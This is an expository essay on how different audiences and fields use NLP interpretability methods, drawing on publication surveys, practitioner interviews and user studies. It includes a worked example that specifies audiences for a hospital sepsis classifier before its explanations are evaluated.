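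One difference between audiences is the scope of explanation they need. End-users want local explanations because they care about the decision that affects them, while business managers usually want global ones. Developers may need a local explanation to investigate an odd failure and a global one to improve a component.

Whether other fields adopt a method also depends on how much access to the model it needs. Some methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, so a regulator could run the same test cases on every company's model. Methods that read activations need access to the model's internals, and their results apply to one model at a time.

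The best way to present an explanation also depends on its audience. Highlighted areas of an image are easy to take in, but a score for every word of a long document can overwhelm an ordinary user. Calderon and Reichart suggest explaining the effect of broader concepts instead, such as the tone of a text or the gender of its writer. Only about 2% of the papers they counted did this.

Audiences also differ in how much they need causal evidence. A scientist looking for new hypotheses can start with a correlation, because a controlled experiment will follow. A doctor or a loan officer acts on the explanation directly, so it has to be faithful, and Calderon and Reichart argue that this requires causal methods. One such method compares the model's predictions for two versions of a text that differ in a single concept.

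Most of these recommendations rest on reasoning about what each group does, and some seem too simple. Calderon and Reichart write that physicians must rely on local explanations. But Suresh and colleagues cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which doctors consistently wanted to know an AI tool's specific limitations so they could allow for them. Those limitations concern the tool's behaviour over many patients, which is the subject of global explanations.

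### Counting the papers

To find out which methods different fields use, Calderon and Reichart searched the Semantic Scholar database and found 14,676 papers with at least one NLP term and one interpretability term in the title or abstract. They used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge from each title and abstract whether the paper was relevant, and to label its field, method and several other properties. They ran the model three times on each paper and took the majority answer. This left 2,009 papers, of which 1,495 were in NLP or elsewhere in computer science and 514 were in other fields.

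One of the two researchers then labelled 100 randomly chosen papers by hand. The model's label matched the human one in 92% of cases for the method and 81% for the scope. In many of the disagreements, the model had answered "unknown". Without these, agreement was at least 92% for every property they compared. The researchers also found that 96% of the papers the model had marked as relevant were relevant. They do not give the share of relevant papers that it wrongly discarded.

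The table shows some of the main categories for 2015 to 2024. Clustering groups texts by their activations and describes each group. Social scientists have used it to follow opinions about COVID-19 vaccines. Explanations in words include extracted rationales and explanations the model writes itself.

| Method | NLP and computer science | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, except LIME and SHAP | 32.8% | 39.0% |
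| LIME and SHAP | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Explanations in words | 14.8% | 15.0% |
| Probing | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| Clustering | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| Analysis of neurons, circuits and other components | 11.2% | 1.8% |

The last row shows the clearest difference. The 1.8% is only nine papers in ten years. Calderon and Reichart also labelled which part of the system each paper explained, and internal components were about five times as common inside NLP as outside it. They conclude that people who do not develop models care less about what happens inside them.

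### Differences between fields

Other fields also differ from one another.

| Field | Local | Global | Needs only inputs and outputs | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP and computer science | 57.3% | 42.7% | 15.4% | 5.2% |
| Healthcare, including psychology | 66.5% | 33.5% | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Neuroscience | 25.0% | 75.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Social sciences, economics and education | 57.7% | 42.3% | 23.1% | 2.0% |

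Calderon and Reichart attribute the high share of local explanations in healthcare to patients and therapists wanting to understand individual decisions. They expect neuroscientists and social scientists to prefer global explanations because their research is about general phenomena. The figures for neuroscience fit this expectation well, but in the social sciences most explanations are local, and the split is almost the same as in NLP.

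The scope figures also partly reflect the choice of method. Where the language model could not classify an explanation as local or global, Calderon and Reichart assigned the label by rule. They counted feature attribution and explanations in words as local, and probing and component analysis as global. A field that often uses SHAP or attention scores will therefore tend to look as if it prefers local explanations, even if its researchers chose those tools for some other reason.

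Causal methods are rare everywhere. Their true share may be somewhat higher than reported, because the language model checked whether the abstract called the method causal, and an abstract might not describe masking words or overwriting activations that way. But even several times the reported 1.9% outside NLP would be a small share for fields in which people make decisions about patients, students and borrowers.

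Outside NLP, the share of interpretability papers that used large language models rose from 18.2% in 2023 to 50.7% in 2024. The next table compares the non-NLP papers from those two years.

| Method | Papers without large language models | Papers with them |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations in words | 6.2% | 48.7% |
| Feature attribution, except LIME and SHAP | 41.9% | 24.3% |
| LIME and SHAP | 17.5% | 4.3% |
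| Clustering | 16.9% | 2.6% |
| Analysis of internal components | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Explanations in words also became more common within NLP, but reached only 30.8% of papers that used large language models. Calderon and Reichart attribute their popularity in other fields to the ease of getting one, since anyone can just ask. Some of the 48.7% may not reflect a wish for explanations, because the category includes step-by-step reasoning, which researchers often request to improve a model's answers.

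Calderon and Reichart call this rapid adoption concerning, because researchers still disagree about how reliable such explanations are. Madsen and colleagues' tests support that concern, since the most faithful type of self-written explanation changed with the task and the model. So although this method spread fastest between fields, users would need to check its faithfulness again in each one.

### Why probing reached neuroscience

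Probing makes up 64% of the neuroscience papers, compared with 11.2% of the NLP papers. Neuroscientists use it to learn how the brain processes language. They give the same text to a person and a language model, record the person's brain activity, and test how closely the model's activations correspond to it. The model provides detailed measurements of the text.

Probing met a need that neuroscientists already had. One of its main weaknesses is that it cannot show that a model uses the information in its activations, but a neuroscientist who wants to know whether the activations correspond to brain activity often does not need that evidence. However, a correspondence does not show that the brain and the model process the text in the same way, so these studies carry a similar risk of overinterpretation.

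The 64% is based on a small number of papers. Fields outside NLP produced only 32 papers on probing in total, so the neuroscience total cannot have been much more than 50. The percentages for model access in neuroscience, 92.6 and 7.4, correspond to 25 and 2 papers. The language model's instructions also defined probing to include comparisons with brain activity, which NLP researchers might not call probing. Neuroscientists probably do favour this technique, but the exact share is uncertain.

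Neuroscientists seem to have recognised that probes, which already existed, suited their question. The count contains no evidence that NLP researchers first named neuroscientists as an audience and then designed probes for them. A clear description of what a probe can and cannot show would have helped neuroscientists see that it suited their question, whichever audience the description was written for.

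### Other explanations for low adoption

Calderon and Reichart suggest that people outside NLP may rarely study neurons and circuits because they have no need to. They also stress that other methods are easier to use. LIME and SHAP have popular, well-documented software packages, and standard data-science libraries include clustering. Calderon and Reichart write that many researchers choose methods "for the wrong reason", meaning familiarity and convenient code. In a 2026 survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, practitioners likewise cited ease of use and popularity more often than rigorous research.

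The count cannot separate need from convenience as reasons for adopting a method, because the methods that explain inputs and outputs also have the best software. A good software package for studying circuits could make them as popular as SHAP if convenience were the whole explanation, but it would make little difference if need were. The success of explanations in words fits both accounts, since they require almost no technical skill and answer the question most users ask.

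Limited access may also be an obstacle, because a hospital or social scientist using a commercial model through its public interface can read the model's explanation of its answer but usually cannot see its activations. Age also matters, because many techniques for analysing components were new when the count ended in 2024. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) reports that social scientists have since begun to use sparse autoencoders to generate hypotheses. The features these autoencoders find may be better suited to finding unexpected themes in large collections of texts than to detecting known concepts, for which ordinary probes have often worked better.

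A method's popularity is poor evidence that it suits its users. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes a search for scientific papers, on all kinds of data, that used explanations to form hypotheses. Of the 56 papers found, 39 used SHAP. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. In about 42.5% of them, the researchers treated an explanation of the model as evidence about the world. For example, some used SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer.

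Wang and colleagues tested this practice on simulated data, where they knew how each variable affected the outcome. The explanations were often right on average but could be badly wrong in individual cases, even when the model was accurate. The main cause was correlation between variables, which allows equally accurate models to rely on different variables, much as a sentiment probe could rely on a review's topic. Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. Their results show that a method can be popular in a field even though many of its users draw conclusions it cannot support, though the evidence is not specific to text.

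All these comparisons depend on a count that may miss methods not mentioned in a paper's abstract. It would also leave out social scientists who analyse texts without using words such as "NLP" or "language model". Because Calderon and Reichart merged computer science with NLP, research on how people interact with computers probably counts as work by developers.

The count measures what researchers in each field publish, and researchers are not always the stakeholders. Patients and therapists do not write most healthcare papers, and a researcher's choice of SHAP does not show that a patient wanted it. The count can suggest what doctors, patients or regulators need, but someone would have to ask or observe them to find out.

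### What Calderon and Reichart recommend

Calderon and Reichart address their recommendations to NLP researchers, and state that the purpose is to bridge the gaps between fields and promote the adoption of NLP methods elsewhere:

- State in the introduction who the method's stakeholders are, what needs it addresses, its core properties and its possible applications inside and outside NLP. They also encourage researchers to demonstrate methods in other fields and publish in interdisciplinary venues.
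- Write user-friendly code, with detailed guides for people without technical training and attractive, easily understood visualisations.
- Investigate whether explanations in words are faithful and can replace established methods, and explore whether and how other fields could use the analysis of internal components.
- Develop more methods that explain concepts, identify causes or build the explanation into the model, and use the abilities of large language models to do so.

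The advice on faithfulness and causal methods could make explanations more accurate, and the advice to name stakeholders is meant to help the right people find and use a method. But researchers could follow all of the recommendations without testing a method on text from the field where its stakeholders work. For example, a paper could name doctors as its audience, describe their needs correctly and still report results only for film reviews.

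The count also does not test whether naming an audience increases adoption, because the language model recorded each paper's field and method but not whether the paper named any stakeholders. A test would have to compare how often an audience later used similar methods whose papers did and did not name it. Even a clear difference would not show whether the explanations were faithful in the new field.

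### What practitioners report

Interviews can reveal reasons that a count of papers misses. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people from nine countries, ten working in industry and five at universities. Fourteen of the 94 experts on an initial list agreed to take part, and a referral added one more. Eight participants had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient methods, for purposes such as detecting hate speech and matching résumés to jobs. Eleven said the methods they used did not meet their goals.

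Most participants wanted to justify a model's decisions, often to clients who would not otherwise trust it. They wanted explanations to be faithful and easy to understand, but had trouble judging their quality because there were no agreed measures or benchmarks. Some struggled with unmaintained software, and others found that the methods needed too much memory or were too slow for real-time use. SHAP and LIME were often impractical for very large models. These complaints suggest that even the methods with the most popular software can be inconvenient.

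The participants were few and had volunteered, so the figure of 11 out of 15 is not a reliable estimate for practitioners in general. The difficulties they describe are more informative. For example, an explanation that is clear to an engineer may mean little to a client, so participants asked for explanations suited to each group's expectations, subject knowledge and technical skill.

Engineers can have the same difficulty. Dhaini and colleagues give the example of an NLP engineer who tries to interpret explanations for a model's decisions on medical texts. Without medical knowledge, the engineer may not understand why the highlighted terms matter and may end up ignoring the explanations. This can happen even if the explanation method works correctly, and even though developers use such methods the most.

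Suresh and colleagues' distinction between kinds of knowledge would have revealed this problem, unlike the label "developers", because the engineer knows about machine learning but not about medicine. The distinction also suggests how to divide the work. The engineer can test faithfulness without medical training, by masking the highlighted terms and comparing the effect with that of masking random ones. A doctor is better placed to judge whether those terms are a sound basis for the decision, and whether the explanation would change what they do for the patient.

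## Choosing the audience and purpose before evaluating an explanation

Naming an audience, as Calderon and Reichart recommend, affects the evaluation only if the description is specific enough that an explanation could fail to meet it. Before testing anything, the researcher can write down:

- the audience, including what they know about the subject and about machine learning
- the decision they will make with the explanation
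- the data they will meet, including where the texts come from and how often the model will be wrong about them
- the property the explanation must have to help with that decision
- a test on those data, and the result that would count as failure

### One classifier, three audiences

Suppose a city hospital trains a classifier on its emergency-department notes to flag patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A rural hospital wants to use the classifier too.

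| | Physician | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to test this patient for sepsis now | What to change in the training data | Whether to approve the classifier |
| New data | The rural hospital's notes over the coming months | Notes from hospitals outside the training data | Notes from every hospital that would use it, with enough patients from each group |
| Explanation | The phrases behind one prediction, and how uncertain the prediction is | The cues that drive predictions across many notes | All the important cues, and their effect on each group of patients |
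| Main properties | Faithful and quick to understand | Faithful and stable | Faithful and complete |
| Failure | Physicians are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones | Rewording a named cue affects predictions no more than rewording random phrases | Changing something the explanation leaves out affects predictions |

Suppose the classifier relies heavily on the phrase "blood cultures sent". Doctors at the city hospital write this when they already suspect an infection, so the classifier's predictions may be accurate but give them little new information.

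A physician who sees this phrase highlighted can discount the warning and look for other signs. But staff at the rural hospital may record laboratory orders in a separate system, so their notes would lack the phrase and the classifier would have to use something else. A faithfulness test on the city's notes could not show whether the highlights are right for those rural notes, so an engineer has to run the masking test on them, with random phrases as the baseline. Rural physicians then judge a set of cases with and without the highlights, including cases the classifier gets wrong.

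The developer needs to know whether the phrase matters across many notes, and one patient's highlights cannot show that. If it does, the developer might remove it from the training notes and retrain the classifier. The old explanations would not show what the retrained classifier relies on, so the developer would have to repeat the test.

An explanation for the regulator could accurately name "blood cultures sent" and still omit that the classifier gives lower scores when a note mentions an interpreter. The regulator can look for such omissions by editing details in the note that the explanation does not mention and checking whether the score changes. It should choose the edits itself, since a developer who knew them could prepare for them. Finding no omissions this way would not prove that there are none.

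### What people say they want

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied whether people want explanations to have different properties for different purposes. The researchers identified six purposes in earlier work: improving a model, assessing what it can do, supporting a decision, adjusting how a system uses one's data, learning about a subject, and auditing. They also compiled 12 criteria for a good explanation, including completeness, stability and translucence. A complete explanation covers everything the system uses, or helps people understand many of its recommendations. Stability means that similar cases get similar explanations. A translucent explanation states its limits, such as the conditions under which it holds.

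They asked 35 experts on explainable AI to rate from 1 to 5 how important each criterion was for each purpose. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or loan approval. The table gives the experts' average ratings for the purposes closest to those of the physician, the developer and the regulator.

| Criterion | Supporting a decision | Improving a model | Auditing |
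|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.14 | 4.61 | 4.54 |
| Translucence | 4.11 | 4.06 | 4.43 |
| Showing the model's uncertainty | 4.26 | 4.24 | 4.00 |
| Stability | 3.83 | 4.27 | 3.83 |
| Completeness | 3.11 | 3.67 | 4.37 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.97 | 3.94 | 3.49 |
| Answering follow-up questions | 4.29 | 3.33 | 3.89 |

Completeness varied most across the six purposes, ranking last of the 12 criteria for supporting a decision and third for auditing. Faithfulness had the highest average over all six, but both experts and non-experts seemed willing to accept a less faithful explanation if it quickly showed what a system can do.

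The non-experts were 32 crowd workers who reported owning financial assets. They rated the criteria for an investment tool after a short training task that explained each criterion. Their priorities changed with the purpose much as the experts' did, but they cared more about explanations tailored to their own needs. For adjusting how a system uses one's data, they rated tailoring 4.09 on average, while the experts rated it 2.94. For decision support, the experts ranked answering follow-up questions first and the crowd workers ranked it seventh. An expert who guessed what users want might therefore build the wrong tool, although Liao and colleagues caution that the two groups may have understood the terms differently.

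The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between the five applications, but only about seven experts considered each one, so the survey could easily have missed real differences. If purpose does matter more than field, an auditor of medical software could reuse much of a specification written for loans.

The 12 criteria don't include faithfulness on new data. Translucence comes closest, because a developer can honestly say where an explanation stops holding only after testing the method outside the data used to build it. Its average rating was above 4 for every purpose.

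Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to weight a method's scores, then adding up the weighted scores for each purpose. Using the ratings themselves as weights would be risky because they are so similar. In the combined results of both surveys, faithfulness is rated 4.22 for decision support, and the 12 ratings add up to 45.37. An explanation that scored zero for faithfulness and full marks for everything else would still get 91% of the maximum. For auditing, where faithfulness was rated clearly highest, it would get 89%. Requiring a minimum score for faithfulness would rule out such an explanation.

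### What helps people in experiments

Surveys record opinions, and people may ask for explanations that do not help them. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead measured whether explanations helped 32 undergraduates predict what a classifier would do. The students made predictions before and after seeing explanations, either for new inputs or for edited versions of inputs they had seen. Half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, so the students could not succeed just by giving the right answer.

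One classifier classified sentences from film reviews, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. LIME's explanations raised the students' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on census records and by 1.0 point on film reviews, but the experiment does not show that LIME is less useful on text. The 95% margins of error were about 9 and 10 points, so the difference between the gains could be anything from about −3 to 23 points. The results do give developers a reason to test LIME separately on text.

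In one case, a method called Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as its explanation for a positive prediction. The students then had to predict the result for the same sentence with "bittersweet" replaced by "teary". The explanation applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet", so they could not use it for the new one.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model's output more accurately when they gave higher ratings. For film reviews, one extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in the students' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. An audience's ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring its decisions.

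*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) compared experts with novices using Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players receive a question word by word and can interrupt to answer. Each player had a computer teammate that answered by finding the best-matching document in its collection. It could show a list of its guesses with scores, passages from the matching documents, or the question with matching words highlighted. The passages came directly from the process that produced the answer, so there was little doubt about their faithfulness.

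Highlights helped the experts most, and passages helped the novices most. Experts benefited further from having both, but novices did not. With explanations, novices interrupted about as early as experts but were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that the novices trusted the computer too much. The experts competed with one another while the novices played alone, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

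In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing, and each person saw four correct answers and four wrong ones.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
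|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the reasoning and the one-sided argument persuade people without informing them. The table only partly supports this, because participants who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers, and no more wrong ones, than participants who saw no explanation. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so even the 7-point advantage of the two-sided arguments on wrong answers could be due to chance.

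Which explanation is best also depends on how often the model is right. If that share is *a*, then:

share of correct judgements = *a* × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

When *a* is 0.5, as in the experiment, this gives 60% for the two-sided arguments and 58% for the one-sided argument. When *a* is 0.9, it gives 66% and 71%, so the order reverses. The calculation reweights results for a new setting, as in transportability. It assumes that people would accept correct and wrong answers at the same rates with a better model, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Missing a case of sepsis would be much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, so a hospital would have to weight the two mistakes separately.

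Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it given time, or could not solve the problem.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might find it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| The model's full reasoning | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
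| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the solution were least accurate with the two-sided arguments, while those who thought they might find it were most accurate with them. Some of these groups may have been tiny. The 61.5% figure, for example, could come from 8 correct judgements out of 13. The pattern is still a reason to describe an audience by what it knows about the case and not only by its profession.

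Even a correct description of an audience can lead to a wrong guess about what will help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, with advice from GPT-4 in different formats or no advice. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice. A ranked list of five diagnoses raised it by only 2.5 points, which was not significant, even though such a list seems to suit doctors, who routinely compare several possible diagnoses. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists adopted its first choice 80% of the time with the list and 30% with the reasoning.

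GPT-4 was also more accurate with step-by-step reasoning, giving the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, compared with 65% for the first choice on its list. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning and 96% with the list. GPT-4's more accurate advice may explain much of the radiologists' gain.

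Smaller studies suggest that expertise affects some outcomes more than others. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), a study of 20 users of a machine-learning tool, novices trusted the explanations more than experts did, and experts were more likely to find them incomplete. In *CafGa* (2025), experts found a tool for customising word-importance scores easier to use than non-experts did. But in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), where 18 students used AI-written explanations of a language model's components, novices scored 95% on comprehension and experts 100%. With scores that high, the test could not have revealed much of a difference.

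### How often researchers do this

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers keep inventing methods before settling what explanations are supposed to achieve. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method and 56% tested faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability, and only 11% included a user study.

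The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With that error rate, the 11% figures could be quite inaccurate, though user studies are probably still uncommon. In a smaller check of papers from ACL 2025, a leading NLP conference, about 20% included user studies. None of the 20 questions covered whether a paper named its audience or tested its method on data from a new domain, so the survey does not show how often researchers do either.

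Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, 24 of them at universities. Fifteen (44.1%) had difficulty understanding the results or explaining them to end users, and the same number did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Only four had checked correctness with a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute the difficulty with end users to a lack of clarity about who explanations are for. But 62% of respondents named machine-learning researchers and practitioners as their intended audience, and half named experts in other fields. So having an audience in mind does not seem to be enough.

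Their checklist asks whether a paper has:

- a precise definition of what its explanations should achieve, based on their use and stakeholders
- claims that an experiment could refute
- a test of faithfulness that fits the stated aim
- a concrete real-world application
- an evaluation in the intended setting with people, or a substitute shown to predict how people will perform

In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about the paper, Srinivas (2026) adds that a good paper need not satisfy every item, and that the team's own papers don't always do so. The second item may be the one exception, since Srinivas advises researchers to consider removing claims that are hard to refute.

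The checklist covers most of the specification for the sepsis classifier. But researchers could satisfy all five items with a study at the city hospital if they described that hospital as the intended setting. Their paper would still contain no evidence about rural notes, so the specification lists the data separately.

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three opposing views. One is that existing methods are too flawed to build foundations on, so researchers should discard them and try new ones. They reply that foundations can be goals and tests for future methods rather than theorems about existing ones.

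Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that quick experiments with new methods can help practitioners sooner, but they expect clear principles to bring larger advances and save effort on dead ends. They have no direct evidence for this prediction.

The remaining view is that agreement will emerge through trial and error, as it did in deep learning, where working methods came before theory. One reply is that deep-learning researchers could see whether accuracy improved, while explanation researchers have no comparable signal. This is convincing for word highlights, where faithfulness tests often give conflicting results, but less so for deception probes, because researchers can measure how many known lies a probe catches. They can do so only because they have a definite purpose, which supports the proposal to choose a purpose before evaluating an explanation.

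### Objections to the proposal

Naming an audience does not make an unfaithful explanation faithful. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, warn that a wrong explanation can be harmful if people find it convincing. They recommend separate tests of whether the underlying information is correct and whether its presentation helps people. Adapting an explanation to its audience can even introduce errors. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) studies language models that describe charts of another model's behaviour in words, and points out that the chart may misrepresent the model or the text may misrepresent the chart.

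Testing whether explanations are "faithful on new text" requires choosing that text, and a stated audience determines which text is relevant. The film editor who received the restaurant classifier needs a test on film reviews, but the length of those reviews also matters. The best attribution method's lead over random highlights in comprehensiveness was about twice as large on whole film reviews as on single sentences, so an editor who handles one-line reviews should rely on the single-sentence result. Specifying the audience can lead to a test that shows the highlights are unreliable before anyone uses them, though it does not improve the highlights themselves.

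Another worry is that every audience would need its own method, splitting the field into ever narrower ones. Chaszczewicz (2023) argues in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that no current method is reliable regardless of the task. The paper finds the same pattern in explanation methods for images, text and graphs, where researchers demonstrate a method in a simple setting, later tests cast doubt on it, and further tests disagree.

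In work on text, for example, Jain and Wallace reported in 2019 that very different attention weights could produce nearly the same prediction, and argued that the weights therefore did not explain it. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to how they had found the alternative weights. Vashishth and colleagues then noted that these studies had all used one type of language task, and argued that attention explained more in others. Chaszczewicz also cites a proof that attribution methods with two common mathematical properties, including integrated gradients and SHAP, cannot in general guarantee better than random guessing on tasks such as finding a misleading cue. These methods may still work for a particular model and task.

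Researchers can still use a general method when they evaluate it for one audience and purpose. The developer and the physician can both use LIME on the sepsis classifier but test it differently. Sokol and Vogt propose a library of components that researchers test separately and then combine, much as programmers test parts of a program before the whole. If highlights prove faithful on rural notes, designers can use them in displays for both physicians and nurses, and only the displays need separate user studies.

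It is uncertain how much such a library would save. Sokol and Vogt suggest that a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation needs only technical tests, because researchers have already tested that type with people. But they also warn that results from user studies often don't transfer to other settings. Chaszczewicz describes two studies of credit-card fraud detection that used the same task and recruited from the same group of experts. One found that explanations improved results, and the other found no significant difference with a slightly different set-up. Evidently, the audience and task alone were not enough to determine whether explanations would help. The specification should therefore include the details of the set-up too, and a result from one study needs repeating before others rely on it.

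Audiences also overlap and change. A physician who serves on a committee that audits the sepsis classifier needs the complete account of it during the audit and the short one while treating a patient. An exam candidate may know one answer and not the next. It therefore helps to specify the decision and the relevant knowledge instead of relying on a job title, as Suresh and colleagues recommend.

When an audience changes, a written specification shows which evidence is out of date. If nurses start using the classifier on the same notes, the masking test still applies but the user study does not. If the hospital starts using it for children, both need repeating. If the highlights lead staff to write notes differently, the data change even with the same audience, and the hospital can notice this only by repeating the masking test periodically.

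Basic research may have no users yet. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that researchers present as useful to stakeholders, not work on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. Requiring researchers to name users could have discouraged early work on probes, which neuroscientists later adopted for their own purpose. Researchers without users can still state what they claim, which texts the claim covers and what result would refute it. For example, a researcher who labels a BERT neuron "song titles" can predict, without naming an audience, that it will respond to song titles in Wikipedia as well as in Quora questions. If the researcher then recommends the neuron for finding song titles in a music archive, the archive's staff become the audience, and the researcher should test the neuron on the archive's texts.
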